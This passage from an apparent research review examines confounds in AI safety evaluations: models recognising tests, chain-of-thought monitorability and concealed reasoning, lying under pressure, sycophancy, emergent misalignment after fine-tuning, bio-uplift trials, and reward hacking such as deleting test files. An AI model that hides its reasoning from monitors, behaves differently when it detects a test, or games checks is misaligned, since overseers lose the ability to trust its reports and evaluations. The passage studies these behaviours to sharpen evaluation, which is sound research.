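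AISI came closer to that control in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which took coding tasks that AISI staff had really given to Claude and reran summaries of them in a simulated test environment. Because the tasks were the same, models could identify the test only from its environment. They had to say which of two transcripts came from the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The real transcripts all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences in writing style should have made the other models' task easier, which strengthens the result.

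The models could still distinguish AISI's sabotage tests from ordinary work, because the tests involved tasks few real users ask for, such as helping to make AI models less likely to preserve themselves. Making the software more realistic cannot remove this clue. Souly and colleagues point out that the clue matters less if the same tasks also occur in real use, because a model would then be equally suspicious in tests and in real use.

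Unprompted mentions of testing do not rise steadily either. The Opus 4.5 preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising the sabotage tests when asked, but without reasoning it raised the possibility of a test in 13% of cases, compared with 27% for Sonnet. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Training can change the rate even when a model's size stays the same. Li and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with the model), that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

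These rates count how often models mention testing while being tested. Without the same count on matched real tasks, we cannot tell how much of this is recognition and how much is a habit of mentioning tests. High rates still have practical consequences. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment.

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported that the model took fewer covert actions when it mentioned being tested. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* attributes this to differences between test scenarios. Some scenarios produced more mentions and less deception than others, but the two had no consistent relationship within a scenario. Apollo therefore no longer considers the correlation clear evidence that GPT-5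 behaved better because it had noticed the test.

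## Is a change in honesty or alignment really a change in competence?

Researchers count how often a model mentions a test by reading its **chain of thought**, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The count is useful only if that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answers. An early study found that the largest models' reasoning was less faithful. Other studies have reported that honesty, flattery and alignment change with a model's size or training. In each case, the score may have changed only because the model became better or worse at the test.

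### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Lanham and colleagues proposed a simple measure of faithfulness in 2023. They asked a model multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning, and used the share of answers that stayed the same as its unfaithfulness score. If reasoning did not change the answer, they argued, the model had probably settled on it anyway and written the reasoning to fit. They tested one family of Anthropic models, with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Unfaithfulness fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters and then rose again.

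But answers can stay the same for other reasons. A weak model that picks "A" every time and a strong model that knows every answer both get the worst possible score, because neither ever changes its answer.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models: Llama 2, Pythia DPO and FLAN. To correct for favourite letters, they shuffled the answer options and asked each question again without reasoning. Then

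corrected unfaithfulness = (share of answers unchanged by reasoning) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling)

With four options, the model that always picks "A" now scores 1/1 = 1. The model that knows every answer follows the right option to its new position, so it picks the same letter only a quarter of the time and scores 1/0.25 = 4.

The correction removed most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the weakest models. Llama 2 models became less faithful with size, with or without the correction. The corrected score also had a strong positive correlation with accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction). Bentham and colleagues doubted that higher accuracy automatically makes a model's reasoning less faithful, and advised against using the measure to assess faithfulness.

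The correction may have produced part of that correlation. Suppose reasoning leaves 60% of answers unchanged in every model. One model can answer 20% of the questions, another can answer 90%, and both pick "A" on the rest. Their corrected scores are 0.71 and 1.85, even though both models depend equally on their reasoning. The R² of 0.74 is therefore weak evidence that the original measure actually measured accuracy. A better reason to distrust the original measure is that it does not distinguish a model that can answer the question from one that defaults to a favourite letter.

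Competence could also explain why unfaithfulness rises in large models. Someone who knows that 7 + 5 = 12 will give the same answer with or without written working, and the working may still be honest. If so, the rise should begin at a smaller model size on easier problems. Bentham and colleagues tested Llama 2 on two-digit and three-digit addition, and the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest unfaithfulness on both. But they had only three model sizes, and 13 billion was the middle one, so a turning point could not have appeared anywhere else.

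Human judgements give a different result. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled reasoning from four models. They judged it unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers (23%) and 204 of 393 wrong ones (52%), so accuracy went with more faithful reasoning on this measure. However, the experts could not observe how a model reached its answer, so they looked for signs such as skipped steps and faulty logic. Those are also signs of poor reasoning, so competence could also explain this result.

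The pattern can also differ between models and between answers. On a set of maths problems, Qwen 2.5 7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (88.6% against 75.3%), but slightly more of its reasoning was unfaithful (26% against 22%).

### Can a monitor still catch misbehaviour?

Reasoning can be useful for safety without being completely faithful, as long as it lets a monitor catch misbehaviour. This property is called **monitorability**. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measures it as

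(share of positive cases the monitor flags) × (share of negative cases it does not flag)

where a positive case might be a run in which the model misbehaves. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. The paper found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. A difference between two models may therefore come from how much they write.

Noise can also affect the comparison. Some of the tests change a prompt and check whether the model's reasoning reveals how the change affected its behaviour. If the model's answers vary randomly, an apparent effect may be due to chance, in which case there is no real effect for the reasoning to reveal. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a filter to make these estimates less sensitive to chance effects.

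OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined whether pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text affect monitorability. It used two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can change what its reasoning shows when told to, which is called controllability.

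Models that predicted unseen text better after pretraining (lower perplexity) were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, although it calls both measures imperfect.

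This is more informative than a plot of monitorability against general capability, because it separates parts of training that such a plot would combine. But both measures test ability, not whether a model leaves out incriminating reasoning when it has a choice.

For some purposes, it does not matter if the change is really a change in competence. A model that can plan a harmful action without writing anything down is harder to monitor, even if it has no tendency to hide its plans. Competence is then a real cause of the risk, and it is a confound only for the claim that the model has become more secretive.

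*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Astra may be concealing more, which would be a change in honesty, or it may need to write less, which would be a change in competence. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that reuses the same layers to do more computation before each word and so could reduce how much the model needs to write. If Astra only needs to write less, it should become easier to monitor on tasks that are too hard to solve without written reasoning, whereas concealment would continue on those tasks.

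The evidence on controllability is mixed. An OpenAI study from March 2026 found that larger open-weight models were somewhat better at controlling their reasoning. It also found that controllability fell with more post-training and with longer thinking. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, can raise controllability. The two studies may have used different training methods or models, but together they suggest that post-training's effect depends on the details of the training.

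Monitorability can also improve without a change in model size. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to include as much information as possible about its output in its reasoning. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that other training had made harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models. This is an experiment on the models themselves, so differences between developers cannot explain the result. It shows that capability alone does not determine monitorability, but not that developers will use such training. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

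### Separating honesty from accuracy

A model can say something false because it is mistaken or because it is lying. Many honesty tests only check whether the statement is true. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, holds the correct belief on a share a of them, and says the opposite of what it believes on a share l, whatever the question. Then

share of true statements = a(1 − l) + (1 − a)l

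If l is 0.1 and a rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of true statements rises from 58% to 82%. The model appears much more honest, although it lies as often as before.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish honesty from accuracy by measuring a model's beliefs separately. They ask the model about a fact in neutral conditions, then give it a reason to lie about the same fact. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answer, so a model that repeats a false belief under pressure is inaccurate but honest.

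Larger models were more accurate on the MASK benchmark, but they were not more honest, so better knowledge cannot explain much of the honesty score. Frontier models that scored well on ordinary truthfulness tests often lied under pressure.

MASK does not remove every competence confound. A weak model with no settled belief has nothing to contradict, so it may look honest by default. One type of MASK prompt partly avoids this problem. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it as giving the model the relevant facts privately and then encouraging it to mislead the user. Any model that understands the prompt knows those facts, so differences in background knowledge should matter less.

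In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used MASK questions to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. The rates they measured before fine-tuning can be used to compare two sizes of model from the same family.

| Model | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 34.8% | 25.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.7% | 19.5% | 57.2% |
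| Gemma 3 4B | 45.7% | 47.8% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.8% | 38.1% | 40.1% |

In both families, the larger model hallucinated and flattered less but deceived about as often. We would expect this if size mainly improves knowledge. Differences between developers cannot explain this pattern, which also agrees with the MASK result.

The deception figures are the least reliable of the three. The two AI judges agreed with human labels on deception at only 0.44 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such errors would shrink a real difference between sizes but would probably not hide a large one. The judges also compared each statement with a reference fact instead of the model's own belief, so they may have counted some honest mistakes as deception.

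### Does flattery take skill?

**Sycophancy** is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al.) later found a similar trend.

A model can repeat a user's view only if it can infer that view. In one of Perez and colleagues' tests, the user mentions a political affiliation and then asks a political question. A weak model may tend to flatter as much as a stronger one but be unable to infer which answer the user would like.

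Suppose each question has two possible answers. A model identifies the user's preferred one with probability q and, when it does, deliberately chooses it with probability s. Otherwise it matches the user half the time. Then

share of answers matching the user = 0.5 + 0.5qs

Suppose a model's willingness to flatter, s, stays at 0.6 while its ability to tell which answer the user prefers, q, rises from 0.2 to 1. The share of its answers that match the user's preference then rises from 56% to 80%. The larger model looks much more sycophantic even though it is no more willing to flatter. Researchers can check for this by asking models which answer the user would prefer. If larger models are no better at identifying that answer, competence is a poor explanation for the trend.

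In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist ran Perez and colleagues' sycophancy questions on OpenAI's base models and found no sycophancy at any size. This result also casts doubt on a general effect of size, because the larger models should have been sycophantic if size alone were the cause. The difference from Perez and colleagues' results may come from the training data or from how each developer set up its models.

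The newer figures from Domingues and colleagues show less sycophancy in larger models, but most of their questions are of a different kind. Only 134 of the 400 use a political affiliation. In the others, the user asserts a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, and the model has to give the correct answer anyway. Knowing that answer makes this easier, so competence makes larger models look *less* sycophantic on these questions.

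The competence explanation therefore predicts opposite trends within the same benchmark. As models improve, they should match users' politics more often and give in to their factual errors less often. If larger models are instead less willing to flatter, both rates should fall. Reporting results for the political questions separately would help distinguish these explanations.

### Misalignment after narrow training

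Some changes in alignment come from training that seems unrelated to it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. This is called **emergent misalignment**. But fine-tuning can also damage a model's abilities, and a damaged model may give bad answers without any change in its disposition.

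Betley and colleagues used two kinds of control to study why models fine-tuned on insecure code became broadly misaligned. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Other models learned from insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, which largely prevented the misalignment. Since these models also learned to write insecure code, any damage to their abilities should have been similar to that in the misaligned models. The result suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters.

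Domingues and colleagues extended the use of controls to eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets, which included insecure code and bad legal, financial and medical advice. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a matched control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings. They then tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they calculated

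shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The shift is the rise in the misbehavior rate divided by the largest rise possible, so the same rise gives a larger shift when the starting rate is high. Gemma 4 31B already deceived in 70% of the deception tests, so an average rise of about 12 percentage points gave a shift of 0.43.

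Lost knowledge is most likely to look like misalignment when a judge compares answers with a reference. The table shows the average shift for the four behaviours scored this way.

| Behaviour | Misaligned training | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The harmful answers in the training data evidently caused most of the increase, rather than fine-tuning in general. The controls used the same test prompts, so the prompts alone did not cause the increase.

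Controls with matched training may not lose the same amount of ability as the misaligned models. On average, models with misaligned training lost 1.4 percentage points on three capability tests, while the controls gained 0.1. This difference is probably too small to matter, because the shifts correlated only weakly with changes in capability (−0.04 to −0.27). A stricter control would reduce a model's capability by as much as the misaligned training did, without showing it harmful answers.

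Domingues and colleagues also flag a result as possibly confounded if capability falls by more than five points while misalignment rises. Two models met this criterion on average across the datasets. Ministral 3 14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest overall shift, 0.565. Gemma 3 4B lost 5.9 points, but its shift (0.217) was almost the same as Gemma 3 12B's (0.220), and the 12B model lost no capability. The loss therefore seems to have had little effect on Gemma 3 4B's shift.

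Ministral's answers to dangerous requests are evidence against a pure loss of competence. A less able model should be worse at giving usable harmful information, but Ministral gave more of it, with a shift of 0.643. Weaker refusals could explain some of the increase, but this would still be a change in behaviour rather than a loss of knowledge.

The flag can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Training on bad legal advice lowered models' scores on a set of science questions by 10.6 points on average. The models may have forgotten some science, or they may have learned to give wrong answers, in which case the capability test is measuring a change in disposition.

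A further problem is that the researchers exclude incoherent answers from the misbehaviour rates. Qwen3 8B's share of coherent answers fell by 27 points, so its remaining answers may not be typical.

The choice of questions also affects the result. On the eight questions usually used to measure emergent misalignment, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the longer test. Researchers who used only the eight questions would have concluded that the training had no effect.

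Susceptibility had no clear relationship with model size. The two newest models had the smallest overall shifts, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. This might mean that newer models resist this kind of training, though a positive control makes that doubtful for Qwen3.8. When Domingues and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 to hallucinate or flatter, neither behaviour increased on subjects absent from the training data. Only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions were left for this check, but the other Qwen models showed large increases on the same questions.

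Qwen3.8 may have kept its alignment because its architecture meant that the fine-tuning barely changed it. The fine-tuning method adds small trainable parts to a model, and in Qwen3.8 it added them to the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers.

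## Do tests of dangerous capability predict what people can do with a model?

Competence can distort an honesty test, but in misuse it is the danger itself. A higher score on questions about hazardous biology or cybersecurity does not show that a model will give an attacker more help, although that is the usual argument. Ren and colleagues' WMDP results suggest that hazardous knowledge rises with other kinds of knowledge, and answering a question is different from helping someone carry out a task.

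### What harmless questions would add

Evaluators could pair each hazard test with harmless questions from the same field, in the same format and of similar difficulty. If a new model gains ten points on both the hazardous and harmless biology questions, it has become better at biology in general, or at the format. If it gains ten points on the hazardous questions and two on the harmless ones, something more specific has changed, perhaps its training data. A model that improves equally on both may still be dangerous, because better general knowledge includes hazardous knowledge, but evaluators would have learned little from the hazard test that they couldn't have learned from an ordinary biology test.

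Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests that come close to this design. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge, and two others, scored by the same rule, cover virology and human pathogens. On the routine test, 13 open-weight models scored between 43% and 59%, while the median for expert biologists was below 33%. Models therefore beat experts on routine questions as well as in virology, where people often cite the result as a warning sign, so the advantage is not specific to hazardous subjects.

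The scoring rule can also exaggerate progress. Each question on the routine test lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others. If a model judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, it gets 0.8⁶ = 26% of questions right. Raising its accuracy per statement to 90% roughly doubles its score, to 53%, and would do the same on a matched set of harmless questions.

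Refusals complicate the comparison, as they did on WMDP. Reflection AI counts any response without the exact answer as wrong on these three tests, so evaluators need to count refusals separately before interpreting a gap between the hazardous and harmless scores.

### Novices with and without a model

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure **harmful capability uplift**, which is how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. In a trial, this is

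uplift = success rate with the model and the internet − success rate with the internet alone

Early trials found that models gave people little advantage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet. A RAND exercise likewise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model.

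*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in mid-2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each participant was in.

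The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The relative rate was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The difference in success rates was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7, which excludes the 15-point gain that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted on average. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial cannot exclude a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

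Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People who used the models more did not succeed more often on the task where the researchers checked this, but this is weak evidence against a benefit because people who are struggling may ask for more help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

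Models made a much larger difference to written and coding tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems with models or with the internet alone. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions.

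This uplift was measured mostly with benchmark scores, which someone could improve just by copying a model's answers, so it is not independent evidence that benchmark scores predict real help. On the routine molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%, so the novices missed many correct answers that the models could have given them.

The one exception works somewhat like a control. On a long virology task, both groups received the key scientific paper, and the group with models did no better (0.53 against 0.58). We would expect this if models mainly help people find knowledge, since both groups already had it. However, some models refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

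Both trials used models of the same generation, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences in model capability cannot easily explain why uplift was large on the computer and small in the laboratory.

### Was the barrier hands-on skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the laboratory result is that people lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is learned by doing and is hard to convey in text. Another is that the models gave bad advice. If people lacked the skill, they should have failed even with a correct plan, whereas bad advice should have led many of them to start with a wrong plan.

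Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this for one task using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people used a workable plan in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 12 of the original 56 (21%).

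Bad advice therefore explains part of the result. The 41% may be too optimistic for everyone else, since people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. Repeating the trial with those models should show more uplift if bad advice was the main barrier, and nearly the same result if the main barrier was hands-on skill.

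Trials can also underestimate what a model makes possible. A post by METR (2026), written by one of the trial's senior authors, points out that a trial measures the model's ability together with the participants' skill at using it. For example, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. The post recommends running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmark tests still predict uplift.

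### Does a more capable model help more?

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable, so the trial can identify the effect of access to a particular model or set of models. It does not randomise capability, so the claim that uplift grows with capability still rests on comparing models. A trial with two models provides only two data points for that comparison, even if it has a thousand participants.

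Anthropic has run the most relevant comparisons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released both models at the same time, so neither the developer nor the release date can explain the difference. But the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic used groups of only eight to ten people in this kind of trial.

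In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote a long laboratory protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures.

| Model | People or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

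From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, accuracy on a virology question test rose from 48% to 57% and critical failures fell, as the usual argument predicts. But people using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using the older Opus 4.5. Everyone had 16 working hours, but the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use them instead of three. The extra day could explain the difference, and so could chance, because the groups were small. Randomly assigning people to an older model, a newer model or the internet, under the same conditions, would remove the differences in timing and participants, but the two models would still differ in more than capability.

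Even a reliable measure of uplift doesn't measure risk, because an attacker also needs motive, money and materials. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

### Persuasion: scale or post-training?

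Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can test many models on thousands of people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, then talked to one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The persuasive effect was the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

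The researchers gave a set of open models identical chat training so they could separate the effects of scale and post-training (the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text). They also tested models with their developers' own post-training.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the computing power, identical chat training | 1.83 |
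| Ten times the computing power, developers' own post-training | 0.32 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

Scale seems to make models more persuasive. But among models with their developers' own post-training, the interval for the effect of scale runs from −1.18 to +1.85. Confounding can hide a real trend as well as create a false one, and here differences in post-training can hide the effect of scale. Someone who tested only these models might conclude that scale doesn't matter.

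Post-training can also matter more than scale. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points to persuasion, so matching the 3.50-point gain from GPT-4o's newer post-training would take about 160 times as much (10^(3.50/1.59)). Using a second model to pick replies made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A general capability score would therefore be a poor guide to which models persuade best.

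The control group accounts for changes that would have happened without persuasion, such as people answering differently the second time, but not for participants who report a change of mind to please the researchers. A wish to please them cannot easily explain why 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. It also matters less when comparing models, because it should inflate all of their effects by a similar amount.

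A second comparison used a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the effect did not come only from reading an AI's arguments.

The models and prompts that persuaded best also tended to produce more false claims. To test whether the false claims themselves were persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information. The instruction did not significantly change the model's persuasiveness (−0.73 points, p = 0.157). But it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

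### How many failures show that a capability is absent?

Developers also make the opposite claim, that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 conference paper, treat this as a one-sided test. Evaluators first choose a threshold p₀, the success rate at which the capability would matter. As in an equivalence test, they assume that the capability is present until the data show otherwise. After k successes in n independent trials, they can conclude that the true rate is below p₀ if

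P(k or fewer successes in n trials, if the true rate is p₀) ≤ 0.05

With no successes, this probability is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Trials, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In another trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked ten biologists to write a plan for a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. If we treat the participants as independent, the true rate of such plans could still be as high as 26%.

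The smallest test that can clear a model will often fail a safe one. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the true rate is half that. The chance of no successes in 299 trials is 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%, so the model would fail nearly four times out of five. Allowing one success requires 473 trials. If evaluators test ten capabilities and want at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them, a simple correction raises the trials needed for each from 299 to 528. Checking results as they come in can reduce the average number of trials by up to 40% when the capability is absent.

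Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the policy claims made from them.

A test record with no harmful outputs is also weak evidence that a new model is safer than an old one if harmful outputs were already rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) analyses a test with 520 trials and a new model that may have halved the rate of harmful outputs. If the old rate was one in 1,000, a record with no harmful outputs is only 1.3 times as likely under the halved rate as under the old one. It would raise someone's confidence in the improvement from 50% to just 56%. If the old rate was one in 100, even a record with one harmful output would favour the halved rate by about seven to one, because the old rate would have produced about five.

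These calculations assume independent trials. If evaluators run a model 100 times on each of ten tasks, their 1,000 results still cover only ten tasks, and the model may fail all ten for reasons that do not apply to an eleventh. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of tasks.

The upper bound also applies only to the model as tested. Someone with better prompts, better tools or more time might succeed where the evaluators failed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues for similar reasons that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on capability. Refusal is one possible cause of failure that evaluators can check. They can repeat the test on a version of the model trained not to refuse, and give the same tasks to human experts. If the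 experts succeed and this version still fails, the tasks are possible and refusal probably doesn't explain the failure.

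## Which designs would test the remaining claims?

Most of the claims covered so far lack a control that researchers could add with existing methods, such as a harmless task to compare with the blackmail test. The table matches each of the five rival explanations to a design that could test it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training.

| Rival explanation | Design | What it assumes | How it could mislead |
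|---|---|---|---|
| Competence confound | A neutral task of equal difficulty, run in the same software | The neutral task takes the same skills as the misbehaviour | If the task is too easy, every model succeeds and skill seems not to matter |
| Developer and release date | Comparisons within a developer, or between checkpoints | Little besides capability differs between the models | Safety training may change too, and errors in the capability score can hide a real effect |
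| Method effect | Two formats crossed with two graders | The graders make different mistakes | Both graders may favour the same style |
| Test items seen in training | New items alongside public ones | Both sets are equally hard | Models may have trained on similar items |
| Chance in a small or selected panel | A second panel, with rules fixed in advance | New models follow the same pattern as old ones | A real change between generations looks like a failed replication |

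### How the designs can fail

A neutral task for the blackmail test could use the same office emails. The model would have to find a fact in them that might persuade a manager to move a meeting, then write the message. This would require careful reading and some persuasion, but no threat.

Matching is harder for cheating, because the honest task and the shortcut each have their own difficulty. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer to a Wordle puzzle. Most of the five models in this experiment took the shortcuts more often as the games got harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports less cheating on a harder set of programming problems, probably because the cheating itself was harder to carry out. A fixed set of tasks therefore gives weak models more reason to cheat but less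 ability to do it, so the correlation between capability and cheating could be positive or negative even if every model were equally willing to cheat.

Comparisons within a developer have a less obvious weakness, which epidemiologists know from studies of siblings. Siblings resemble each other, so errors in measuring the exposure make up more of the difference between them. In a linear model,

share of the true slope that remains = (reliability − r) / (1 − r)

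where r is the correlation between the siblings' measured exposures. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, simulated 2,000 sibling pairs with a real effect and no confounding. With a reliability of 0.7 and a sibling correlation of 0.4, about 90% of the simulated samples wrongly indicated family confounding at the 5% level.

Suppose the capability scores of models from the same developer correlate at 0.6. Wang and colleagues found reliabilities of at least 0.96 for MMLU and GPQA, and a reliability of 0.96 would preserve 90% of the slope within developers. But those tests measure knowledge, and if only 70% of the variation in scores reflects the ability that matters for an agent, only a quarter of the slope remains. A weak correlation within developers would then be poor evidence that differences between developers explained the original correlation.

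Comparing checkpoints of one model removes differences in developer and almost all differences in date. *Countdown-Code* tests each model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning. However, these stages can change a model's disposition as well as its ability. A better design gives models of several sizes identical training, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for persuasion.

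Researchers can separate a method effect from a real one by varying the format independently of the subject, as Devbunova did for evaluation awareness. They can vary the graders in the same way, using graders that work differently from one another. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and AI judges to detect cheating on programming problems. Hidden tests sometimes failed honest programs that had missed an unusual case. The file check flagged Gemini for deleting a test file even when its program was correct. Because these methods fail for different reasons, agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between two AI judges.

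New items show whether a correlation depends on material that models saw in training. If it does, the correlation should appear on public items and mostly disappear on new ones. Models that finished training before the public items came out have seen neither set, so their scores can show whether the two sets are equally hard. Researchers need to keep the new items private and replace them once developers could have collected them.

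The work by Wang and colleagues is a useful example of testing a correlation on a second panel. They found a correlation of +0.41 between one R-Judge measure and avoiding misconduct on 18 models, then decided to stop pursuing it if it fell below 0.30 on a larger panel. They stopped when the correlation fell to +0.23 on 25 models. Their later rules excluded models only for technical reasons, such as too few usable answers, regardless of the safety result.

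Exclusions can still bias a result. Two models had no AgentHarm score, so Wang and colleagues tried every possible pair of scores for them. The adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But they planned each stage after seeing earlier results, and no independent party recorded when they wrote the plans. Registering the plans publicly would provide that record, and reporting the new models separately would help with the plans' dependence on earlier results.

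### A developer's next model as a control

Another way to check for differences between developers, proposed here by analogy, comes from research on air pollution. It is not an established method for AI models.
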